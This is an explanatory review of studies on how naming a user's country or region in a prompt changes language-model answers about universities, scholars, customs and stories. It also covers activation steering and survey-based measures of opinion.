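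The evidence best fits a fault in how the answers were processed. South Africa dropped out of the results for three models from three companies, and Canada's score in all three was identical to four decimal places. Llama's total doubled, and the number of different programmes fell by more than half in every model. This could all have happened if the added sentence changed the layout of the answers and the software misread some of them.

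A prompt about the student's region might also make a model more likely to write "Università di Bologna" instead of "University of Bologna", and a strict text comparison would accept only the form in the catalogue. Mismatched names could also explain Brazil's zeros under both prompts, if the catalogue has "Universidade de São Paulo" and the models wrote the name in English.

This is an inference from the published totals, which cannot confirm it. Shailya and colleagues promise to make their prompts and evaluation framework public. The framework's code should show how it matches names and handles unlisted universities, but telling the explanations apart also requires the models' raw answers. Reading each model's 90 replies to South African students would probably be enough to explain why South Africa disappeared.

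### Whether prompts can close the gap

Shailya and colleagues conclude that "user-side prompts alone cannot bridge these knowledge gaps". They note that adding a field of study and a strong academic record didn't remove the biases either. They recommend changing the models themselves, for example by penalizing unfair results during training and using more training text from outside the West.

The practical part of this conclusion is fairly well supported for a student using one of these three models. The added sentence made every model suggest less prestigious universities and improved accessibility modestly at best. Its effect on any one country was erratic, and the student would have no way to tell whether it had helped.

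The evidence does not fully support the phrase "knowledge gaps". South Africa, Italy, Japan and Germany scored well in at least one model until the prompt changed, the opposite of what a knowledge gap would produce. The experiment also tested only one wording of the constraint, which was vague and was added to a prompt that already gave the student's nationality. "Suggest three universities in Brazil" is just as easy to type and states the region unambiguously.

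The paper lists "essential context data" among its remedies, and a prompt can include such data. A student could paste in a national list of accredited universities, or a chatbot with web search could fetch one. The experiment didn't test either, so its negative result applies only to prompts that give instructions without such data.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on larger models or on models released in 2026. More capable models may well interpret the request better and know more universities, but how they would score is unknown. Repeating the original experiment would take few resources. All three models are free to download, and the team estimates that its 32,400 answers took 45 to 50 hours of computing on Nvidia T4 chips through the online service Kaggle. Adding a direct request for universities in each of the 40 countries would add little computing time.

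## Naming a country when asking for scholars

The sentence added in the university experiment did not specify which region the student meant. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) asked 43 models to recommend scholars, and every request placed the asker in one of five named countries. On average, 92% of the identifiable scholars were based in Japan when the prompt named Japan, and 45% were based in Ecuador when it named Ecuador. The prompt never required local scholars, so this gap is easy to misread.

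### The request

The prompt first gives the model the persona of either a PhD student seeking an advisor or a director or recruiter seeking hires, in Ecuador, Germany, Japan, Canada or South Africa. It then asks for one, five or ten professors, junior or senior, who have collaborated in a given field and done "independent and impactful research" in a given subfield. The prompts cover six fields (biology, computer science, mathematics, physics, psychology and sociology), each with two subfields. The team wrote the prompt in English, Spanish and German.

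All the combinations make 2,160 prompts. Each model answered each prompt ten times, for a total of 928,800 queries. The models range from about 2 billion to about 400 billion weights, and the newest date from 2025. About 86% of the responses were usable.

The listed conditions cover field, subfield and seniority, but not country. "Seeking an advisor in Ecuador" could be a location statement, meaning that the student is in Ecuador, or a region constraint, meaning that the advisor should be. A model that suggests a professor in Madrid therefore violates no stated condition.

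The experiment also has no base prompt, because every version names a country. It can compare the answers for Ecuador and Germany, but it can't measure how much naming either country changed them.

### Checking the names

*Factuality* is the share of recommended people who exist in a reference database and meet a stated criterion. The team looked up each name in two large catalogues of researchers, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and counted a person as real if the name closely matched an entry. For each match, they then checked whether the person worked in the requested field, had a career length that fitted the requested seniority, and gave an address in the named country on their most recent paper.

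Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues call the result of the country check "location factuality". That term makes a foreign scholar sound like a factual error, so *local share* is a better name here. The local share excludes invented people, so if a model names ten people and only two exist, both in Ecuador, the local share is 100%.

A match shows only that somebody with that name has published. Two people checked 38 recommendations by hand, and the software's result on whether the person existed matched theirs in 36 cases. The published accuracy rates imply that 21 of the 38 people were real but only 3 were listed with the right affiliation. The sample is tiny, but a user who wants to write to these people should look up the address first.

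### Which parts of the prompt mattered

Scores differ from answer to answer, and the team wanted to know how much of that variation went with each ingredient of the prompt. They used a variance decomposition. Suppose someone has to guess the local share of an answer without knowing anything about the prompt. The best guess is the overall average, and it will often be far off. If the guesser learns which country the prompt named, the average for that country is a better guess. The variance accounted for by country is the proportion by which this knowledge shrinks the squared errors, after allowing for the other ingredients. (The measure, ω², also includes a small correction for chance.)

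| Variation accounted for by | Name exists | Right field | Right seniority | Local share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country named | 5% | 2% | 2% | 22% |
| Prompt language | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Role (student or recruiter) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Length of list | 1% | 24% | 6% | 10% |
| Field and subfield | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Seniority requested | 0% | 0% | 31% | 0% |
| Model | 23% | 6% | 2% | 3% |
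| Left over | 70% | 59% | 54% | 60% |

The columns do not add up to exactly 100%, partly because of rounding and partly because some combinations produced fewer usable answers than others.

The country was the only one of the persona's three parts that mattered much. The asker's role (student or recruiter) and the language made almost no difference.

The result for language is weaker than it looks because the analysis adds up separate effects, with no interaction term for language and country. If Spanish helped a model recall scholars in Ecuador but not in the other four countries, averaging would hide most of that benefit. Prompting in the local language could therefore still help, as it did with the exam questions in INCLUDE-2.0. None of the prompts were in Japanese, so this was not tested for Japan.

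Even a small percentage in this table can reflect a difference that users would notice. Country accounts for only 5% of the variation in whether a name is real, yet the average share of real names was 57% for South Africa and 84% for Japan. Single answers vary so widely that this 27-point gap explains little of the total variation.

### Japan, Ecuador and South Africa

Germany, the reference country, had an average local share of 74%. Japan's was about 18 percentage points higher and Ecuador's about 30 points lower. The lists also differed in which scholars they named.

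| Country named | Ethnic diversity | Location diversity | Scholars in the most-published third | Scholars in the most-cited third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | 0.28 | 0.93 | 19% | 19% |
| Germany | 0.26 | 0.85 | 33% | 30% |
| Japan | 0.02 | 0.68 | 50% | 40% |
| Canada | 0.32 | 0.87 | 34% | 39% |
| South Africa | 0.28 | 0.91 | 20% | 21% |

The diversity scores are based on entropy, a measure of how evenly a list is spread over groups:

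diversity = −(sum of p × log p over the groups) / log n

Here p is a group's share of the list and n is the number of possible groups. With four groups, the score is 0 if the whole list comes from one group, 0.5 if it is split evenly between two, and 1 if it is spread evenly over all four.

Japan's lists were the most homogeneous on both diversity measures, largely because of its high local share. A list of people who work in Japan will mostly contain Japanese names. The software that guessed ethnicity from names also used four American categories, one of which is "Asian", so a list that mixed Japanese, Chinese and Indian scholars would score 0 for ethnic diversity. A score of 0.02 is not a problem for a student looking for an advisor in Japan.

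The location diversity scores are harder to interpret because they don't quite match their definition. Lists of one person average 0.98, although one person in one country should score 0. The ranking of countries still seems plausible, with Japan lowest and Ecuador highest.

Japan's lists also contained more highly published scholars. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that the databases may have merged different people whose names look the same in the Latin alphabet. This would inflate publication counts, as would the team's rule of choosing the most-cited person when names in OpenAlex were identical. Common names may also make Japan's results look better than they are, because a plausible Japanese name invented by a model has a fair chance of matching someone who has published a paper.

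According to the paper's abstract, prompts naming South Africa gave less factual lists, and the averages in the appendix support this for one kind of factuality. Only 57% of the names recommended for South Africa were real, compared with 71% for Germany. Among the real names, South African recommendations were slightly more likely than German ones to be in the right field. The main text describes the local share as the only measure of technical quality that the persona affected, which is inconsistent with the 14-point gap in the share of real names.

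Missing knowledge could explain part of South Africa's result. In *Remembering Unequally*, Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025) gave three models the names of 1,596 researchers from eight world regions and asked for their coauthors, without web search. Every model named a significantly larger share of the coauthors of highly cited researchers than of less cited ones. Models asked for scholars in South Africa may have learned little about them, and may make up what is missing.

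Sub-Saharan Africa was an exception in that study, at least for DeepSeek R1, which did about as well for less cited researchers there as for highly cited ones. Kalhor and Mashhadi read this as a sign of more balanced representation, but it could also mean that the model had little information about either group.

The databases could also explain some of the gap. The Semantic Scholar data ends in 2019, and an invented name is less likely to match someone by accident in a smaller research community. Someone would have to search by hand for a sample of the unmatched South African names to tell these explanations apart.

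### What Ecuador's low score means

For Ecuador, 45% of the recommendations were local, but the other 55% were not necessarily wrong. A PhD student in Quito may well want an advisor abroad, and a university there may want to hire from Colombia or Spain.

Regional prompting may have worked for Ecuador, although using Germany as the reference makes it look like a failure. Ecuador has a tiny fraction of the world's researchers, so a prompt that named no country would probably return almost none of them, and going from nearly zero to 45% would be a large gain in coverage. German researchers would presumably have appeared in some lists anyway, so 74% may be a smaller multiple of Germany's default share. A base prompt that named no country would have settled this by measuring both default shares.

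The local share also does not measure how many different people the models named. Ecuador would still score well if the models kept recommending the same three professors in Quito. The invented three-country region described earlier had the same concentration problem, but among countries rather than individuals.

Someone who wants local scholars can add the country to the conditions, as in "currently employed at a university in Ecuador". The experiment did not test such a prompt, so its effect on the local share is unknown. If the share stayed near 45%, missing knowledge would become a much more likely explanation.

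### Why the choice of model seemed to matter so little

In the university experiment, the regional prompt raised Australia's score in Gemma and lowered it in Llama. This seems to contradict the scholar experiment, where the choice of model accounted for only 2% to 6% of the variation in field, seniority and local share.

Some of the contrast depends on which figures are compared. The 2% to 6% range leaves out the most basic check, whether the recommended person exists. On that check, the choice of model accounted for 23% of the variation, far more than any other factor. The average share of real names ran from 22% for OLMo 2 13B to 92% for Mistral Large. For seven models, all with fewer than 14 billion weights, more than half of the recommended names were invented or at least could not be matched to a real person. One of these, with only 29% real names, was a version of Mistral 7B, one of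 the three similarly small models in the university experiment.

The 2% to 6% are shares of all variation, as in the table above, although the paper's charts label them as shares of *explained* variation. The model accounted for about 4% of the explained variation in seniority, 8% in local share and 15% in field.

More importantly, the analysis could not have detected the kind of swing that the university experiment found, because it has a term for the model and a term for the country but none for the two in combination. Suppose model A returns 90% local scholars for Japan and 10% for Ecuador, and model B does the reverse. Both models average 50%, and so do both countries. The analysis would attribute none of the variation to the model or the country and would count all of it as unexplained. For local share, 60% of the variation is unexplained. Some of that is chance, since the same prompt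 gives different names each time, but some could be this kind of disagreement between models.

The scoring also differs. A single well-ranked university can greatly change a country's GRS, so small differences between models look large. The local share, by contrast, is a proportion averaged over thousands of answers, and 40 of the 43 models averaged between 66% and 90%.

The task probably contributed too, because "in Japan" leaves much less room for disagreement than "regionally accessible" did. The number of models seems the least likely explanation, because testing 43 instead of 3 gives a more reliable estimate of how much models differ but doesn't make them differ less.

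So the scholar experiment gives no reason to assume that a regional prompt works equally well in every model. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues have released their data, and researchers could test whether it does without running new queries, by adding a term for each pairing of model and country to the analysis.

### Longer lists

Models seemed to meet the conditions less well when asked for longer lists. Lists of ten had a local share 0.22 lower and a field score 0.42 lower than lists of one. This may be because a model can name, say, two suitable specialists in a country and has to fill the other eight places with people from other countries or fields.

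The size of the effect is doubtful, however, because lists of one scholar scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on these checks. Such high scores are hard to believe, especially as half of the requests were for junior professors, who are difficult for models to identify. The software may have left out lists in which nobody met the condition.

For example, suppose each recommended person has a 70% chance of being local, whatever the length of the list. Seven in ten one-person lists would score 1 and the rest would score 0, so the true average would be 0.7. If the software drops the zeros, that average rises to 1. Almost every ten-person list would include at least one local scholar, so the average for those lists would stay at 0.7. The scores would then show a fall of 0.3 from one-person to ten-person lists, even though the model did equally well on both.

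The weakest models' scores also suggest this. Only 22% of the people OLMo 2 13B named existed, yet 99% of those were in the right field, compared with 63% for Mistral Large. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues attribute such high scores to models that completed few answers, but OLMo 2 13B gave a usable answer practically every time. Dropping scores of zero would explain its result better, because a list with only one real person would then either score 1 or not be counted. It would also raise the score of any country for which models often name nobody local, so Ecuador's true local share may be below 45%.

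An earlier paper in the same series, also called *Whose Name Comes Up?*, provides better evidence on list length. Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) asked 22 models for physicists. When they asked for the five most influential, 95% of the names belonged to real physicists, compared with 86% when they asked for the top hundred. On the longer lists, 18% of the entries were repeats, while the lists of five had none. The requests also differ in difficulty, because the five most influential physicists are the easiest to recall. Still, a model will probably run out of names much sooner when asked for scholars from a thinly documented country than when asked for famous physicists, so a short list is the safer request.

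### Asking for a more varied list

Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) began the series with an audit that found inconsistencies and biases in the physicists that six open-weight models recommended. Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested whether users could correct such biases themselves. They added different constraints to the request for a hundred leading physicists. Some versions asked for a balance of genders or ethnicities, some for only one group, some for people with more or fewer than 1,000 citations, and one just for a diverse list. They checked the names against authors in American Physical Society journals and used software to guess gender and ethnicity from the names.

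Asking for a gender balance made the lists more diverse, but fewer of the names belonged to real physicists. Among the gender constraints, asking for only women lowered factuality most, and asking for only men had little effect. Among the ethnic constraints, asking for only Black physicists lowered factuality most. Asking for physicists with few citations also made the lists more varied and less factual. A general request for diversity that named no group reliably increased only gender diversity, and it often lowered factuality.

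Constraints reduced accuracy only slightly when they matched the kinds of people the model would have named by default, and more when they did not. The same was true of career stage. In a separate task, 80% of the people named for requests for senior physicists were senior, but only 15% of those named for requests for early-career physicists were early-career.

A less factual list can still be more useful. Suppose an ordinary list of a hundred names contains 86 real physicists, including 9 women, while a list requested with balance in mind contains 70, including 25 women (the 86 is the measured average and the other figures are invented). The second list has more false names but almost three times as many real women to contact. Whether it is better depends on how easily the user can check a name.

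Part of the fall may also come from how it was measured. The check can count a real physicist as invented if they have never published in the Society's journals, and a constraint that steers the model away from the most prominent people makes it more likely to name such a physicist. The QS ranking posed the same problem for university advice.

Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested whether web search, which lets a model look people up, would reduce invented names in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Search alone barely changed factuality on the hundred-name task, perhaps because about 90% of these models' names were already real, and it tended to make the lists less diverse across the tasks. Combining search with a diversity constraint raised diversity by less than the constraint alone did, and caused larger losses in factuality and usable answers. They attribute the narrower lists to search finding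 people who are visible online, which favours senior scholars and those in richer countries. The experiments on news cover how search behaves when the user's location changes.

Espín-Noboa and Méndez conclude that the tension between factuality and fair representation "appears structural" and that users cannot resolve it by prompting. The evidence supports this for the constraints they tested, but more diverse lists need not be less accurate. Without any constraint, the two DeepSeek models in the study had the highest factuality of all 22 models and were also among the best on gender and ethnic diversity. A user may therefore gain more by changing models than by adding a sentence to the prompt.

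### What carries over to countries

These constraints dealt with gender, ethnicity and citations, not countries, and only in physics, so they provide at best indirect evidence about regional prompts.

Some of the findings probably do not transfer. Models sometimes refused to select physicists by perceived ethnicity, calling it discriminatory, and such constraints made refusals more common. In the scholar experiment, the choice of country had almost no effect on how often models refused. A country is also easier to verify than a perceived ethnicity, because published papers give an address.

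A regional prompt also has a different aim from a request for gender balance. It usually narrows a list to one place, much as a request for women only narrows it to one gender. A successful regional prompt should therefore reduce geographic diversity, as it did for Japan. The geographic equivalent of requesting gender balance would be requesting scholars from many countries, which neither study tested. That request might well suit someone organising an international conference better.

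The drawbacks of moving away from the default probably do carry over to prompts that name a country. South Africa's lists contained fewer highly published scholars than Japan's and more names that matched nobody, just as the lists of women or of rarely cited physicists contained more false names than the default. In both studies, gaps in the databases may exaggerate these drawbacks. Users can also limit the harm from false names, which are easier to detect than omissions. Someone in Johannesburg who asks for ten possible collaborators can look up all ten in a few minutes and discard the four or so who don't seem to exist, but they can't tell from a default list which local researchers it left out.

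## Telling a model where the user lives: better local answers, less variety

The scholar experiment had no base prompt for comparison. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions with and without a location. Their first example is pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. GPT-4o answers "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan. The model has stored the Japanese fact, but asking in Japanese isn't enough to bring it out.

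### Two languages, with and without a location

The experiment tested every combination of prompt language (English or a local language) and location (an opening statement such as "I live in Turkey", or none). The team paired English with the United States, Turkish with Turkey, Russian with Russia, French with France and Bengali with Bangladesh. They tested seven models, ranging from three with about 8 billion weights to GPT-4o.

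Each question offers two answers, usually a local one and an American one. Some questions are about the user, such as which name is likely to be theirs (Sergey or Bill) or which city they probably live in (Istanbul or Chicago). Others are about customs, such as the most common alcoholic drink "around here" (rakı or whiskey). OpenAI's o1-preview model wrote one set of customs questions, and the other comes from CulturalBench, an existing test, with the country names removed.

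The *explicit–implicit localization gap* compares two of the four combinations:

gap = share of local answers (English, with "I live in X") − share of local answers (local language, no location)

The gap was usually above 10 percentage points, and it reached 68 points for Bengali in Aya-8B, a model built for many languages. Larger models of the same family had smaller gaps. Gemma 2 27B had a gap of 22 points, compared with 35 for Gemma 2 9B, and Llama 3.1 70B had a gap of 20 points, compared with 37 for Llama 3.1 8B.

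Because the language changes along with the location, the gap also reflects how well a model reads the language. A model with poor Bengali will do badly in Bengali whatever it knows about Bangladesh. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of language and location by asking about 80 models both general and local questions in English and 13 other languages. On general questions, models did better in English than in any other language. On average, if a model had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in English, its chance fell to about 31% in the local language.

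Once the team subtracted this handicap, the local language gave better access to local knowledge in 98% of model-language combinations. With the handicap included, French and Chinese beat English on local questions, while Telugu and Nepali did worse. These questions named the country in both languages, so the result applies directly to regional prompts. Someone in France should probably name France and write in French, while someone in Nepal may do better naming Nepal in English.

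### What the location statement improves

Veselovsky and colleagues give a breakdown by type of question for Gemma 2 9B. Guessing would score 50%.

| Question | Local answers, no location | Local answers, location stated | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's city | 43% | 100% | 57 |
| User's name | 61% | 91% | 30 |
| Customs (written by o1-preview) | 56% | 79% | 23 |
| Customs (CulturalBench) | 75% | 86% | 11 |

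The gains are largest where the location nearly gives away the answer. Anyone who reads "I live in Turkey" will pick Istanbul over Chicago, even if they know nothing about Turkish life. Names and cities make up 60% of the questions, so the overall gap exaggerates the benefit for someone asking about customs. The scoring also counts a refusal as a failure to give the local answer, although refusing is sensible when the location is unknown. Without a location, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the city questions and 32% of the name questions.

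With only two options, a model could also score well just by avoiding the American one, so the team repeated the test with five options, one from each country, where guessing would score 20%. Without a location, the share of local answers ranged from 22% for the United States to 42% for Bangladesh. With a location, it was between 84% and 91% for every country, so avoiding the American option does not explain the benefit. The low American figure suggests that, without a location, the model was closer to guessing than to favouring the United States.

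Putting a single local word before the question, such as "baklava" or "lira" for Turkey, closed much of the gap in every model and language, so a full sentence may not be necessary.

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries, such as what a host in Indonesia should do with a wrapped present (set it aside to open later). The models chose between two answers and, in a harder test, wrote their own advice. Naming the country raised accuracy on the two-option questions by 6 to 11 points. It raised the share of written advice that matched the documented custom by 15 to 23 points, to between 58% and 75%. Two other language models judged the matches, and human annotators agreed with them about 86% of the time.

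Naming the country helped most for countries outside the English-speaking world. With no country named, advice matched the customs of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States 22 to 26 points more often than those of the other 70 countries. Naming the country cut that lead to 7 to 9 points. It improved free-text answers about as much for Qwen-3.5-27B, the largest of the three models, as for Gemma-3-12B, so the gap persists in at least some newer models. The leading commercial models are much stronger than either.

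Sometimes a regional prompt lowers the score without making the answer worse. In *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) asked for a popular amusement-park snack in Azerbaijan. The answer to a plain prompt was the name of a pastry, "Somsa/Samsa". When the prompt also asked for an answer "for someone living in" the region, the answer was a full sentence about a different pastry, pakhlava. Scoring depends on a match with a short reference answer, so the sentence was more likely to fail even if pakhlava was a reasonable suggestion.

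### Less variety and more stereotypes

Veselovsky and colleagues also wrote 24 open-ended requests. A few invite local detail, such as a recipe for a local dish, but most do not, such as a story about a boy and his kite or an explanation of photosynthesis for a five-year-old. Five models answered each request 30 times in each language, with and without a location.

The team measured variety with an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with related content get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists, giving a score of 1 if they point in the same direction when treated as vectors and a score near 0 if the texts have little in common. Higher average similarity therefore means less variety.

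| Model | No location | Location stated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.337 | 0.368 | +0.031 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.333 | 0.359 | +0.026 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.301 | 0.332 | +0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.298 | 0.323 | +0.025 |
| GPT-4o | 0.317 | 0.324 | +0.007 |

Similarity rose in all five models, but each average has a standard error of 0.006 to 0.008, so GPT-4o's rise could easily be due to chance. In the other four, similarity rose by 8% to 10%. The loss of variety also differed by country. In Llama 3.1 8B, similarity rose from 0.379 to 0.439 for Turkish users but only from 0.243 to 0.246 for Americans writing in English.

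Some of this increase may not matter to users. Thirty stories about a boy and his kite would normally score far above 0.34, so the averages probably include pairs of answers to different requests. If a kite story and an explanation of gravity both mention Turkey, they become more similar even if the kite stories have as many different plots as before. Comparing only answers to the same request would measure the loss of variety better.

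GPT-4o judged which answer in each pair relied more on clichés about the country, with ties allowed. When Gemma 2 9B was given no location, its answers were judged more stereotyped in about 1% of comparisons or fewer. With a location, the figure was 13% for Bangladesh, 16% for Russia, 19% for France, 22% for Turkey and 40% for the United States. In one answer for the United States, for example, the recipe for "something distinctly American" was shrimp and grits.

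The same judge also rated answers as more faithful to the culture when the prompt stated the location. Stereotyping and faithfulness can rise together because an explanation of photosynthesis with no local detail can be neither stereotyped nor faithful. Some increase in stereotyping is almost unavoidable once a model adds local detail. The team asked no readers from Turkey or Bangladesh, so it is unknown how much the stereotyping would bother people there.

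Stories can also vary within one country and still be much the same from country to country. Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, asked five models for children's stories for 193 nationalities. They trained a program to identify the nationality from the text, and it was nearly always right on GPT-4o mini's stories. When they masked the 9% to 17% of each model's vocabulary most closely tied to particular countries, the program did no better than random guessing. Much of the local colour came from substituting words. For example, the phrase "there lived a young boy named" appeared in stories for all 193 nationalities, followed by Timmy for America, Liwei for China and Arjun for India.

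The masked stories were more alike than the originals, which Bhatt and colleagues take as a sign of a shared template. But even after masking, two GPT-4o mini stories for different nationalities shared only about 2% of their four-word sequences. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* provides stronger evidence that plots repeat. In that 2025 paper, GPT-4o mini wrote 11,800 stories for 236 countries, and in most of them someone in a small town settles a minor conflict by reviving a tradition and organising a community event.

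Bhatt and colleagues also checked the country-specific words against a list of known stereotypes and found matches for 61 countries. For 19 of these, mostly in Africa and West Asia, the matching words were offensive on average. Few words matched (at most 2% of any country's list in GPT-4o mini's stories), so one or two insults can determine a country's average. Neither study of stories included a version without a nationality. The studies show that naming a country often leaves the plot unchanged, but not that it makes the plot more conventional.

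### Finding the local answer inside the model

"I live in Turkey" doesn't mention rakı, so a model that then picks rakı must have stored the association. Veselovsky and colleagues used Gemma 2 9B to investigate where the location takes effect. The model processes text in 42 layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. *Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the model into another:

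1. Run a question with a location statement, labelling the options A and B, and save the last token's activation after a chosen layer.
2. Run the same question without the location, labelling the options 1 and 2.
3. At the same layer of this second run, replace the last token's activation with the saved one, and let the model finish.
4. Repeat for other layers.

Because the two prompts label their options differently, the model's answer shows what the copied activation contains. Suppose option 1 is whiskey and option 2 is rakı. Copying the activation at an early layer doesn't change the model's answer. Copying it at a late layer makes the model answer "B", a label that exists only in the first prompt, so the activation already contains the finished answer. Copying it in between, at roughly layers 23 to 30, makes the model much more likely to answer "2". At these layers, the activation carries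 the preference for the local answer but not the answer's label, and the model applies that preference to a prompt that never mentions Turkey.

The same layers mattered when the only clue in the first prompt was its language, but the effect was weaker. This fits the pumpkin example, in which Japanese alone wasn't enough.

Arif and colleagues measured how much naming a country shifts a model's activation just before the answer begins. Naming the United States caused the smallest shift in all three of their models, as expected if a model given no location already treats the user as American. Naming a country also tended to help more when it caused a larger shift, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65.

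The difference between activations with and without a location can also replace the sentence in the prompt. Veselovsky and colleagues averaged the activations over many questions and subtracted:

steering vector = average activation with location − average activation without it

new activation = old activation + α × steering vector

The software adds the vector at one layer while the model writes, and α sets its strength. The user's prompt doesn't mention a place. A vector built only from questions about names also increased local answers about cities and customs, so it seems to represent the country in general rather than the answers to particular questions.

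### Steering compared with the sentence

Steering was less effective at producing local answers than a sentence stating the user's location. A steering vector built from the translated prompts raised Gemma 2 9B's score from 43% to 80% on cities and from 61% to 74% on names. On the two sets of customs questions, steering raised the score only from 56% to 61% and from 75% to 77%, whereas the sentence raised it to 79% and 86%. With five options, steering towards France raised the score from 23% to 31%, and stating the location raised it to 86%.

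Steering preserved more variety than the sentence did. In Turkish, the average similarity was 0.396 without a location, 0.411 with steering and 0.434 with the sentence. The results for stereotypes and faithfulness were less consistent. The table gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o judged each version more stereotyped or more faithful.

| Country | Stereotyped: sentence | Stereotyped: steering | Faithful: sentence | Faithful: steering |
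|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 13% | 11% | 18% | 46% |
| France | 19% | 27% | 17% | 31% |
| Russia | 16% | 9% | 21% | 25% |
| Turkey | 22% | 10% | 27% | 20% |
| United States | 40% | 16% | 15% | 16% |

Veselovsky and colleagues conclude that steering produces less stereotyped answers, except for France, and more faithful ones, except for Turkey. But the margins of error are wide and overlap in every comparison except stereotyping for the United States and faithfulness for Bangladesh, so only those two differences look secure.

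In the sample answers, the vector also seems to have steered the model to roughly the right part of the world without identifying the country. When steered towards Turkey, the model described the dabke, a dance it placed in Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine, and gave a recipe for a Syrian dip. Steering towards Bangladesh produced a classical dance from Tamil Nadu in India, and steering towards Russia produced Ukrainian borscht. Naming the country in the prompt, as in "I live in Bangladesh", makes this mistake much less likely.

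Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) found something similar with a more selective method in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognisable topic. For example, one feature responds to olives and olive oil and is active for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. They built steering vectors for 22 countries from the features that best distinguish those countries, and compared the results with the prompt "I am from" followed by the country.

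On Gemma 2 9B, the judges preferred steering for faithfulness in 48% of comparisons and the prompt in 24%. For the rarity of cultural details, they preferred steering in 53% and the prompt in 17%. The faithfulness result partly reflects tuning, because the team chose each country's steering strength to score higher on faithfulness than the prompt. The rarity result is more convincing, and suggests that naming a country in the prompt mostly brings out its best-known symbols. For Egypt and Israel, steering alone lost to the prompt on faithfulness, but it worked better when the prompt also named the country. Combining steering with the prompt did best overall.

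Steering can also damage longer answers. In *YaPO*, Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026) tested the simple averaging method on the smaller Gemma 2 2B. On Portuguese questions that named the country, multiple-choice accuracy rose from 26% to 43%, but the score for free-text answers fell from 5.8 to 2.6 out of 10. Their own method avoids this by learning the vector from pairs of better and worse answers. On Arabic questions that didn't name the country, it raised the free-text score from 3.0 to 3.4, slightly above the 3.1 from naming the country without steering. In Portuguese, it didn't change the free-text score, and naming the country worked better.

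Steering requires access to the model's activations, so someone using ChatGPT through a website can't do it. The company that runs the service could, and Khanuja and colleagues did their work at Google DeepMind. Everyone else has to choose whether to mention the location, and the loss of variety is a good reason to leave it out of requests where place doesn't matter.

### Countries that models know less about

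Neither a sentence nor a vector can bring out knowledge a model lacks, and most of these tests cover well-documented countries. Khanuja and colleagues excluded every country with fewer than 500 entries in their source of cultural facts, which left Egypt as the only African country and Mexico as the only Latin American one.

Bounhar and colleagues covered some less documented places, and compared countries that share a language. These are the multiple-choice scores of Gemma 2 2B without steering:

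| Place | Country not named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 36.0% | 43.1% |
| Portugal | 28.7% | 33.5% |
| Brazil | 17.7% | 23.4% |
| Levant | 10.3% | 15.0% |
| Mozambique | 19.3% | 21.8% |
| Saudi Arabia | 16.7% | 16.1% |
| Morocco | 12.6% | 12.6% |

Naming the country helped most for Egypt, which already had the highest score, and did nothing for Morocco. Even the learned steering vector raised Morocco's score only to 14.0%. Missing knowledge would explain this, but another language model, Gemini, wrote the reference answers, which may be less reliable for Morocco. The model tested is also very small, and a larger one might well do better.

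Models can also lack knowledge about regions of a well-documented country. In *Common to Whom?* (2026), models scored only 50% to 53% on customs specific to regions of India. When asked which colours people in West India avoid, they gave the correct answer, black on auspicious holidays, but obscured it with general remarks about mourning and particular weekdays. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models have less knowledge of taboos from Orthodox Europe and from West and South Asia than of those from English-speaking countries. It also reports that models often recognise a taboo when asked about it but don't apply that knowledge in their behaviour.

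When naming the country isn't enough, a user can supply some of the missing information. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a test of Southeast Asian cultural understanding, models improved most when the prompt combined a cultural persona with a summary of the topic. Step-by-step reasoning mostly didn't help, although it had helped models recall Wikipedia facts in Calderon and colleagues' experiment.

Arif and colleagues tested the most direct version, stating both the country and the relevant custom. The share of advice that matched the real custom rose to between 93% and 96%. When they stated the opposite of the real custom, the share fell to between 16% and 43%, lower than with no country at all. Users who know the custom can therefore supply knowledge the model lacks, but those who have it wrong can't count on the model to correct them.

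## Asking a model to answer as people in a given country would

To study values, researchers ask a model survey questions and compare its answers with those of people in each country. They do this because a question such as whether abortion is ever justified has no reference answer, and people in every country disagree about it, whereas a scorer can check advice about a wrapped present in Indonesia against a documented custom.

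### Comparing a model with a survey

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, took 2,556 multiple-choice questions from two international surveys, Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. They put the questions to a model from Anthropic, where they worked, and recorded the probability it gave each option. Their score compares these probabilities with the shares of people in a country who chose each option:

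similarity = 1 − √(½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M))

P is the model's set of probabilities, Q is the country's set of shares, and M is the average of the two. KL(P, M) is the sum of p × log(p / m) over the options. With logarithms to base 2, the similarity is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. A country's overall score is the average over all questions.

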